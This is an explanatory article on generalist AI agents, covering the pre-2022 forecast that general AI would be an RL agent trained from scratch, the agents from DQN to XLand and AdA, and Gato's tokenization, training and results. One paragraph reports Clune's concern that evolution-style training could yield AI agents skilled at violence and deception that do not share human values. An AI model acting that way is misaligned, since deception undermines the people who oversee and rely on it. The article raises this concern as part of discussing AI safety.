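# Generalist agents built on foundation models, from Gato to SIMA and Genie

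## The forecast that general AI would be an agent trained from scratch

A generalist agent is one neural network, with one set of weights, that acts in many different environments, such as video games, simulators, ordinary computer programs or a robot's physical surroundings. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, produced several of the best-known examples. Gato, from 2022, handles hundreds of tasks, and the SIMA agents of 2024 and 2025 follow plain-language instructions in 3D games. The company's Genie models generate playable worlds for agents to act in.

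All of these systems learn from large stores of recorded data. Before 2022, many researchers instead expected the first general AI, meaning roughly a system as smart as a person or smarter, to be an agent that began with random weights and learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, with no human examples to copy. This forecast was rarely stated in full. Parts of it appeared in research papers, company plans and launch posts from about 2016 to 2021, and different writers committed to different parts.

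### Observation, action and reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) write the agent as a function, $A_t = \alpha(H_t)$, where the history $H_t$ is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The environment is a second function, $O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ represents chance. The environment includes everything outside the part that makes decisions, even the agent's own body. At each step the environment also emits a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal.

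A small example comes from XLand, a generator of 3D worlds and games built at DeepMind and described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). A player earns a reward of 1 on every time step it spends near a purple sphere and 0 on every other step. If it starts beside the sphere, it only needs to stand still. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and may also have to remember which paths it has tried or intercept the sphere as it rolls away. A player has to search and remember to collect a lot of reward, even though neither is part of the reward rule.

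The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected discounted return:

$$V_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps, which in XLand is 900, or two minutes of play. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a player that reaches the sphere at step 10 and stays there has a return of about 90, while one that arrives at step 100 gets about 37. An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights, so its first moves are random, and it has to find some reward by chance before it has anything to learn from.

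### Learning from recorded data

Behaviour cloning avoids trial and error. Someone records what a demonstrator saw and did, and the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, without needing a reward. Silver and colleagues grant that the method has worked well where human examples are plentiful and practice is expensive, but they think a fixed set of data limits what an agent can learn. Their example is that recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to contain all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

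Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general data, such as web text or video, before adapting it to a particular task. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people adapt to many uses. Such models can process language, images and video fluently, but *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) calls them "disembodied and passive", because nobody trained them to act or to learn from the consequences. A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given an action. An agent can use a world model to plan, or can practise in it instead of in the real environment.

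### The people who made the forecast

The best-known defence of reward as the way to reach general AI is *Reward is enough*, whose four authors all worked at DeepMind. The first of its two claims is that the many abilities that make up intelligence, wherever it occurs, all help an agent maximise reward in its environment. A squirrel that acts to keep its hunger low, for example, must recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are and even bluff so that others do not steal them. The reward itself can be trivial. In the paper's most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects, and in a world as complex as the natural one, maximising that reward could eventually lead it to use tools and vehicles, persuade others and build a corporation to collect pebbles.

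Second, Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents placed in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated forms of intelligence, and that this would be "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence. Part of their evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which discovered new opening sequences while learning Go, even though it received a reward only at the end of each game. They call Go a simple environment, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need in a richer one.

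The conjecture is that reward suffices. It sets no date and leaves open whether another method produces general AI first, so a general AI built mostly from human text would not refute it. A failed RL agent would not refute it either, since a defender can always answer that the agent was too weak or its environment too poor. A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its defenders repeated it instead of offering specific evidence.

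*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) compared two routes to general AI. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someday combine dozens or hundreds of them in a single machine. On the other route, an "AI-generating algorithm" learns the network's architecture, the learning rule and the environments to train in. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, thought the second route was more likely to produce general AI first, but attached "high uncertainty" to that judgement.

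Clune argued from two precedents. In computer vision, features learned by neural networks replaced hand-designed ones after 2012, and he expected the same to happen to the hand-designed parts of machine learning systems. Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, had also produced the human mind, given the right conditions and enormous amounts of computation. He acknowledged that nobody yet had enough computation for his approach. The manual approach needed less, and he expected it to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term.

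Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied part. Self-play, in which an agent improves against copies of itself, had produced very strong Go players, but it would never produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the environment, a Go board, never changes. His group's first attempt to solve this, an algorithm called POET, generated obstacle courses for a simulated robot. It starts with one easy course and one agent. Once the agent does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, say with a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps the new course only if at least one existing agent can cope with it and none finds it too easy, then places a copy of the best agent there to continue training. POET also moves agents between courses, which often allows progress on a course whose own agent has stopped improving. However, POET could vary only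 a few features of the terrain, so it could not create a course with a door, or a world with chess or mathematics.

Even this prediction is hard to score. Clune allowed that the manual route might need only a few building blocks, and added that if everything is learned from a few basic principles, the result looks more like an AI-generating algorithm than manual engineering. A very large network trained on web text with one simple objective arguably fits that description rather well, although people designed its architecture by hand and its data do not come from generated environments.

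Most of the other statements from these years are working assumptions. They show what a laboratory was building towards and can be compared with what it did later, but they are not predictions of what the first general AI will be. In a list of technical goals signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, OpenAI (2016) planned to measure its progress by how well a single agent achieved its user's goals across a wide range of environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. One goal was an agent able to solve any game in the initial set. OpenAI also wrote that its current ideas would not be enough for the long-term aim.

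In December 2016 OpenAI launched Universe, a platform where agents could practise with existing software. According to bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* (2016), an agent saw the screen and sent keyboard and mouse input, so the programs needed no modification. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported more than a thousand games, plus desktop programs such as web browsers, which agents would learn through experimentation and positive reward. OpenAI's launch post, quoted in Dice's *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016), set the goal of a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, and called this "a major step towards general intelligence". The post also argued, in a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*,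 that agents had to experience "a wide repertoire of tasks". Its example was AlphaGo, which could beat anyone at Go but could not play a different board game just from an explanation of the rules. When OpenAI returned to computer use years later, it started from a pretrained foundation model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*.

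Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, went a little further than the launch post in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI. Clark (2016) wrote that the new contest in AI was "about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He thought data had been the crucial resource while researchers mostly trained classifiers, and that it would now be the ability to create or obtain many rich environments for RL agents. He pointed to Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind, which had all built or planned such environments around games like StarCraft and Minecraft. His forecast can be tested fairly directly against later events.

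DeepMind's founders made a less specific forecast. Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) wrote that science would need general-purpose learning systems "capable of developing their own understanding of a problem from scratch", and called this the focus of the company's long-term research. By 2021 the XLand project had tested a version of the idea, using deep RL to train agents on generated tasks that changed as the agents improved.

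The same picture of advanced AI shaped some of the writing on safety. Clune worried that an algorithm that generates AI is by design a runaway process, and that its products would be less likely to share human values than a machine assembled piece by piece. If researchers copied the ruthless competition of natural evolution, they might get agents skilled at violence and deception, because those traits win in that kind of simulated world. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) answered Silver and colleagues directly, arguing that a single-number reward is not enough to produce a general AI aligned with human interests.

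### Five claims

The forecast divides into five claims, and each can hold or fail without the others.

1. Learning starts from random weights, without human data.
2. It happens by acting in environments.
3. Reward is the main training signal.
4. Breadth comes from the variety of environments.
5. Language comes late, as one skill among many.

| Source | Random weights, no human data | Acting in environments | Reward as main signal | Breadth from varied environments | Language late |
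|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2016 | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Universe launch, in MIT Technology Review and IBTimes UK | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Clark, 2016 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Hassabis and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, loosely | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clune, 2019 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
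| Stooke and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No language used |
| Silver and colleagues, 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Only the XLand project comes close to all five, and it was an experiment, not a forecast. The two sources that look furthest ahead are both less strict about starting from random weights than the label "from scratch" suggests. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need innate knowledge, as a newborn gazelle does when it has to run from a lion, and that designers may build it in, though they doubt that such knowledge can go very far. Clune wanted a learner that begins like a human newborn, but suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it could set tasks such as imitating people in YouTube videos or solving textbook problems.

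OpenAI and Clune wanted many environments, but Silver and colleagues argue that one is enough if it is as rich as the natural world. In their example, an animal that eats fruit meets a new tree every day and may also face injury or drought, so it has to generalise within a single life.

The claim about language has the least support. OpenAI's 2016 goals listed an agent that understands natural language alongside a household robot and a game player, without suggesting that language should come later. XLand doesn't address the question, because each player's goal is a logical formula built from relations such as "near", "on" and "holding". Clune imagined language emerging among populations of agents in generated worlds. Only Silver and colleagues discuss learning language by predicting text, the approach that later became dominant. They cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and acknowledge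 the success of this approach, but they doubt that it can produce the full range of linguistic ability, because people use language to get things done in situations that no collection of text can cover in advance. They argue that an agent learns to speak and understand language for much the same reason it learns to see, because doing so brings it more reward.

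## Agents trained from scratch, 2013 to 2023

The agents that made this forecast look reasonable played games and could not read or write. In six years, such agents progressed from playing Pong to beating the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team game with prize pools of tens of millions of dollars.

### From Atari to StarCraft

DeepMind's DQN (short for deep Q-network) learned Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. Its network, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues explain in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), takes in the last four frames and outputs one number for each joystick action. That number, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the discounted return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. Perfect estimates would satisfy the Bellman equation:

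$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $a'$ is any action available there. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. DQN's estimates start out random, so the two sides of the equation differ, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Suppose the network estimates a move's value at 3, the move's reward is 1 point, and the network estimates the best next move's value at 4. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the right-hand side is $1 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.96$, so training raises the estimate of 3.

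At first DQN moves at random. The share of random moves falls to 10% over the first million frames and stays there, so the agent keeps exploring. It learns from random samples of its last million frames, because consecutive frames are too similar to train on efficiently in order. After ten million frames, at least 46 hours of play at the console's speed, DQN beat all earlier methods at six of seven games and a human expert at three. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and settings for all seven games, but each game needed its own weights. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

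AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2018, started from random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. After each game against itself, the network is trained to better predict the moves that the search ranked highly and the game's result. Training for chess took about 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

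Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, was not given the rules of the games. It learned a world model that predicted rewards, good moves and outcomes, and chose its moves by searching with that model. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new best average score across 57 Atari games. In its largest Atari experiment, however, it used 20 billion frames of each game, 2,000 times as many as DQN. Both AlphaZero and MuZero needed a new network for each game.

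Dota 2 was a bigger jump, because a match lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI estimated that the agent played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months, by running many games at once. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 games that were counted as wins because the human players abandoned them. Without those games, the win rate was about 99.0%.

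OpenAI Five learned without copying human games, but it still had a good deal of human help. It received the state of the game as arrays of numbers rather than as screen images. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which its heroes bought items, and it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Team members who knew the game also added rewards for things other than winning, such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important for successful training.

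DeepMind started training AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, from human play rather than from scratch. It first used behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded human games, because random play in a game with so many possible actions rarely produces a sound strategy. This stage alone placed AlphaStar above about 84% of human players. AlphaStar then trained by self-play in a league that included agents trained only to find the others' weaknesses. Human data still mattered at this stage, because training penalised the agent for straying too far from human play. In an early version, each agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft. By late 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

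Expert agents of this kind later served as teachers for Gato, which learned many of its games by copying them.

### New levels and moved paddles

DeepMind and OpenAI had mostly tested these agents on the games used to train them, so it was unclear how well the agents would play if a game changed. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Schema Networks* using Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a DeepMind successor to DQN, on 200,000 frames of the standard game and then had it play four altered versions with no further training. In one version the paddle was a few pixels higher, and in another there was a wall in the middle of the screen. In the third, the target was a group of bricks that jumped elsewhere when the ball hit it. The fourth had no bricks, only three balls to keep in the air.

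Some of the A3C agents saw only the image, while others also got extra input marking where the objects were. Schema Networks, the rival method that Kansky and colleagues had invented, learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan. The average scores per episode were:

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, objects marked | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.33 |
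| Paddle moved up | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Jumping target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The experiment has flaws. It lacks A3C's score on the standard game, so readers cannot calculate how far A3C's performance fell. A3C had 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of what DQN had, and its results varied widely, with a spread of 20 points around its score of 0.60 with the moved paddle. However, Kansky and colleagues averaged only the best two of five A3C runs, which favours A3C. A person who can play Breakout also does not need retraining when the paddle moves a few pixels.

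Better evidence came from OpenAI's Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates the levels at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers can train an agent on some levels of a game and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps, using PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. Agents trained on small sets nearly always did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels for a single game.

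In another test, the agent played the levels in a fixed order, always starting from the first and advancing only when it finished a level, roughly as in an Atari game. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general. This casts some doubt on high Atari scores, since Atari agents also meet nearly identical situations repeatedly. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reported significant gaps in all 16 games for leading algorithms such as PPO.

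Procgen also gave supporters of the forecast some encouragement. The gap closed when there was enough variety, and larger networks generalised better. In many games, training scores rose as the number of levels grew, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually makes training performance worse. The failures therefore seemed to be due partly to a shortage of environments.

### Universe

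OpenAI had already tried to provide a large number of environments with Universe, its 2016 platform for training agents on existing software. But software made for people is poorly suited to training an agent that starts with random weights. The programs ran at ordinary speed through a remote desktop, so agents gained experience slowly. Many programs also had no built-in score, and an agent that presses keys at random in a web browser will almost never complete a task such as booking a flight.

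Agents can fail to learn anything when random play almost never finds a reward. Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level of this kind from each of eight Procgen games, and PPO averaged exactly 0 on all eight after 200 million steps.

OpenAI later deprecated Universe and pointed its users to Gym Retro, a collection of old console games that emulators can run much faster than real time. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on Universe, came to think the project was too early. Gym Retro solved the speed problem but did not offer enough variety. In OpenAI's tests with Sonic the Hedgehog, according to Cobbe and colleagues, agents struggled to generalise from the game's few training levels.

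### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind generated its own environments in XLand, where each task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A program builds the world from floor tiles and ramps, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The goals are formulas that draw on a set of about 200 basic conditions. Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than $10^{16}$ layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

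Many of these tasks are too hard or too easy to teach a given agent much, so the training method filters them. It runs the agent and a policy that acts at random ten times each on a task. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely gets a high score but usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. Several agents train in parallel with different thresholds for this test, and from time to time a copy of a better agent and its thresholds replaces a worse one.

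The process runs for five generations. Each new generation starts out partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one (called distillation) and also plays against earlier winners. The first two generations earn reward for making their goal true, then false, then true again, which encourages a beginner to move things around. When Stooke and colleagues removed both the task selection and this special reward, agents starting from random weights failed to learn any meaningful policy, even though the tasks were still varied.

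With the full method, the final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, none of which appeared in training. Its median score was 112% of a reference level set by other DeepMind agents, not by people. The agent could also play hand-made versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In one world without ramps, it threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply throw objects when it has no better idea. In a version of rock, paper, scissors where the opponent always went for the yellow sphere, the agent learned to steal that sphere but never deliberately picked up the purple one, which would have beaten yellow.

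The XLand agent had one attempt at each new task, while its successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), gets several and has to improve from one to the next. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that can be hidden from the player. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. If the goal is to hold a purple cube, the player has to discover the rule by experiment.

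During training, AdA gets up to six trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial but the agent keeps its memory, so a policy earns more reward if it experiments early and then uses what it found. In this approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, slow training over billions of steps produces a network that can pick up a new task in minutes without changing its weights. AdA's memory is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it can look back over many earlier moves. A plain recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a running summary, did not adapt.

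AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Its training lasted 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at its rate of 7.5 decisions a second. It used no human demonstrations. For the first 4 billion steps it partly imitated a smaller agent, which DeepMind had also trained from scratch.

Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to human players. Both the players and AdA improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so it is safer to compare rates of improvement than final scores. Even so, this result is the decade's strongest evidence that an agent can become adaptable without human data, at least inside one simulator.

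### Building the environments by hand

AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little chance to learn it. Bauer and colleagues showed AdA human demonstrations at the start of some tasks. This worked very well in some cases but could not make up for gaps in the training tasks.

More tasks of the same kind do help. When Bauer and colleagues enlarged the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, scores rose, especially on the tasks where the agent did worst and for the larger of two networks. They also compared pools of equal size and found that simpler environments could limit the gains from a bigger network. The simulator therefore has to become richer as the agent grows, and in XLand DeepMind's staff did that work by designing the tiles, shapes, relations and form of the hidden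 rules. A generator can combine these parts into more than $10^{40}$ tasks, but just as Clune's POET could never produce a door, none of these tasks will contain a web page or a sentence of English.

Stooke and colleagues described their learning process as potentially open-ended, limited only by the agent's network and by what the environment space can express. Bauer and colleagues wrote that RL agents could learn from their own experience instead of large datasets if rich enough physical worlds or simulations were available. The environment is a severe limit, because in 2023 no such simulation existed for most of what people do, and writing one by hand would have meant anticipating everything an agent might need to learn. DeepMind's Genie models later tried to get around this by learning from video to generate playable worlds.

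## Gato, 2022: one network for hundreds of tasks

By 2022 DeepMind had many specialist agents that could each play one game or control one simulated body, and it used them to generate training data for Gato, a single network with 1.18 billion parameters, or weights. Gato can play Atari games, steer simulated robots, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and hold a rudimentary conversation. It learned all of this from recorded data, without acting in an environment or receiving a reward during training.

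### Turning everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer that, much like a language model, reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Gato's developers had to turn game screens, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into sequences of tokens too.

A standard program splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers, from 0 to 1,023, so Gato uses them as they are. The same numbers also stand for pieces of text, but the network can distinguish the two uses from the rest of the sequence.

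Joint angles, speeds and torques (turning forces) are harder, because they can take any value. Gato sorts them into 1,024 bins and gives each bin a token, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Since a sensor reading might be 0.01 or 200, Gato first squeezes readings into the range from −1 to 1 with a formula called mu-law encoding, which engineers originally used to compress telephone speech:

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(\mu|x| + 1)}{\log(\mu M + 1)}, \qquad \mu = 100,\ M = 256$$

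Here $x$ is the reading and $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is its sign. A joint speed of 10 becomes 0.681, which falls in bin 860 and gets the token 32,860. The logarithm gives small readings much finer bins than large ones. About 233 bins cover the readings between 0 and 1, while the readings between 100 and 101 span only half a bin. The torques Gato outputs already lie between −1 and 1, so Gato bins them without using the formula. A torque of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

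Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them from left to right and top to bottom. A small network turns each patch directly into a list of numbers, without first assigning it a token number. This list is the same length as the one that represents a word. The transformer can then treat patches, words and torques alike.

A recording of an agent becomes one long sequence of tokens. Each timestep contains the tokens for the observation, then a separator, then the tokens for the action.

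This approach is simple and very general, but images use up space quickly, and Gato's context holds only 1,024 tokens. A game screen of 96 by 96 pixels makes 6 × 6 = 36 patches. With a separator and one button press, each timestep takes 38 tokens, so only 26 complete timesteps fit. Atari agents usually choose an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so the context would cover less than two seconds of play.

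### Learning to predict the teacher's action

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)}, \ldots, s_{l-1}^{(b)}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of sequences, $L$ is the length of each sequence, and $s_l^{(b)}$ is token $l$ in sequence $b$. $p_\theta$ is the probability Gato assigned to the token that came next. If a teacher pressed "left" and Gato had assigned "left" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add 0.11.

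The mask, $m(b,l)$, is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. As DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* explains, Gato therefore predicts only text and actions. It takes images and joint readings as input but isn't trained to predict the next ones, so its training doesn't directly teach it how an environment will respond.

This is behaviour cloning when the data are recordings of agents, and ordinary language modelling when the data are text. Gato's developers thought reinforcement learning from stored data might work too, but they chose supervised learning for its simplicity. Reward still influenced Gato indirectly, because most of its teacher agents had learned from it. For some environments, the developers also kept only episodes in which the teacher scored at least 80% of its expert level.

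Gato can't always work out its task from its observations alone. The same robot arm, with the same objects in front of it, might have to open a drawer in one task and press a button in another. Gato's developers therefore gave a quarter of the training sequences a prompt taken from another episode of the same task by the same teacher. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, to show what success looks like, and the rest came from anywhere in it.

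Gato starts play with a prompt of this kind, usually a successful demonstration. The environment then supplies an observation, which Gato turns into tokens and adds to the sequence. Gato predicts the action one token at a time, so a robot arm with several joints needs several predictions for a single movement. Once the action is complete, the program decodes it and sends it to the environment, which returns a new observation, and the process repeats. Gato's parameters don't change during play.

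### The teachers and their recordings

Gato drew 85.3% of its training sequences from control data, meaning recordings of agents acting, and the other 14.7% from text and captioned images. Unlike later agents that start from a large language model, Gato began with random weights, and language was a small part of its training.

| Source of control data | Tasks | Share of sampling weight | Main teacher |
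|---|---|---|---|
| DM Lab, first-person 3D levels | 254 | 9.4% | One RL agent |
| Atari, standard and extra games | 79 | 19.5% | RL agents |
| DM Control Suite, simple simulated bodies | 110 | 17.8% | RL agents |
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | 46 | 9.1% | A scripted program |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 45 | 9.0% | RL agents |
| Modular RL, simulated walkers | 38 | 8.2% | RL agents |
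| Procgen | 16 | 5.3% | RL agents |
| Other simulators and a real robot arm | 8 | 7.0% | Mixed |

Gato's tasks included several environments that researchers had built for agents trained from scratch. DeepMind had already trained such agents by trial and error, and Gato could learn from the results without repeating the process. Gato therefore depended on somebody having solved a task beforehand.

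Training ran for 1 million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so Gato processed about $5.2 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six per parameter per token:

$$6ND \approx 6 \times (1.18 \times 10^9) \times (5.24 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{21}$$

By the same rule, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens two years earlier, took about 85 times as much computation as Gato. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could choose actions fast enough to control a real robot arm.

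### What Gato could do

DeepMind scored Gato on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the expert Gato learned from gets 100%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. This is impressive breadth for one network, but the count overstates Gato's ability. A score of 50% can still mean poor performance, and many of the tasks were alike, with 254 of them set in the similar 3D worlds of DM Lab.

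The DM Lab expert was also unusual because DeepMind had trained it on only 18 tasks, then recorded it attempting 255 without further training. For most of these tasks, Gato's score therefore measures how close it came to an agent that had never trained on them.

Gato averaged 93.2% of expert score in BabyAI and 87.0% in Meta-World, but only 63.6% in the DM Control Suite and 30.9% on Atari. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. Its conversation and captions were much weaker, and its developers found many of its replies superficial or factually wrong.

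In a second experiment, DeepMind trained the same architecture on Atari recordings alone. This version beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, and in the other seven its teachers had scored below the human average. The quality of the recorded play limited both networks, but Gato reached human level in barely half of the 44 games where the teachers had. It probably had too little capacity, or too little practice in each domain, to learn everything well at once.

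DeepMind compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger versions scored higher after training on the same number of tokens. But three sizes give only a short trend, and the comparison used tasks from the training set, so it is weak evidence of how well a much larger Gato would handle unfamiliar tasks.

Gato faced a harder test on a real robot arm. In one benchmark, the arm has to stack a red object on a blue one, using shapes that Gato didn't see in training. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for the best earlier method, a specialist. Gato had learned hundreds of other tasks and still performed about as well as the specialist.

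DeepMind then changed the task to stacking blue on green. It fine-tuned Gato, continuing its training on demonstrations that people had recorded of the new task. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations alone succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts, or 0.5%. That network often moved towards the blue object and sometimes picked it up, but it almost never built a stable stack.

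Gato's earlier training clearly helped here, though much of it involved the same arm and the same kind of objects. The comparison can't show whether the Atari, text or 3D maze data contributed anything. To find that out, DeepMind had to vary the data the network was trained on before fine-tuning.

### Four tasks that Gato had never seen

DeepMind kept four tasks out of training. In the first, a cart has to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. In the second, a simulated Meta-World arm assembles two parts. The third is a DM Lab level where the agent collects apples in a particular order, and the fourth is the Atari game Boxing.

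For each task, DeepMind fine-tuned four networks on the same demonstrations. One had been pretrained on all of Gato's other data, one only on data from the task's domain, and one only on text and images. The fourth started from random weights. Because every variant needed its own training run, DeepMind used the 364-million-parameter version.

| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
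|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Meta-World assembly | Best, by a small margin | Close second | Worse than random weights |
| DM Lab apples | Near the maximum reward | About the same | Some benefit |
| Atari Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

The cart and pole task gives the clearest sign that data from other domains can help. The extra gain on the assembly task was smaller but consistent across different numbers of demonstrations. In DM Lab, pretraining on other DM Lab levels already brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, leaving almost no room for improvement.

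Pretraining on text and images made the network worse at assembly, a case of negative transfer, where earlier training hinders later learning. The assembly task uses joint readings and no images, so it had very little in common with captions and web text. The same pretraining helped in DM Lab. DeepMind's explanation was that DM Lab's images look fairly natural, so experience with photographs carries over.

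On Boxing, the network that started from random weights seemed to do better than all three pretrained networks, even the one trained on dozens of other Atari games. DeepMind suggested that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. That may be right, but a person who has played other video games would expect some of that experience to help.

*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, presents one giant network doing the work of 600 smaller ones as not very impressive. It calls the fine-tuning results "fascinating" because Gato beat networks trained specifically for the new task in three of four cases. The table supports a more modest conclusion, since pretraining on the task's own domain gave most or all of the benefit in all three cases.

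Someone with a new robot task could fine-tune an existing specialist for a similar task instead of first training a network like Gato on 600 others. A specialist is usually smaller, and similar tasks transfer best. But a suitable specialist may not exist, or its owner may not share it. Recordings can also come from people or slow planning programs, in which case there is no network to fine-tune. Gato can learn from recordings from all these sources, but its 2022 results did not show a large benefit from mixing them.

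DeepMind hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, without fine-tuning. GPT-3 could often learn this way from a few examples, a skill called in-context learning. But prompting helped Gato little on new tasks. DeepMind attributed this to Gato's short context, since a demonstration with images soon fills 1,024 tokens. Gato mainly used the prompts to identify which of its known tasks to perform. A year later, AdA could adapt to new tasks without fine-tuning, but only inside one simulator.

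### "The Game is Over!"

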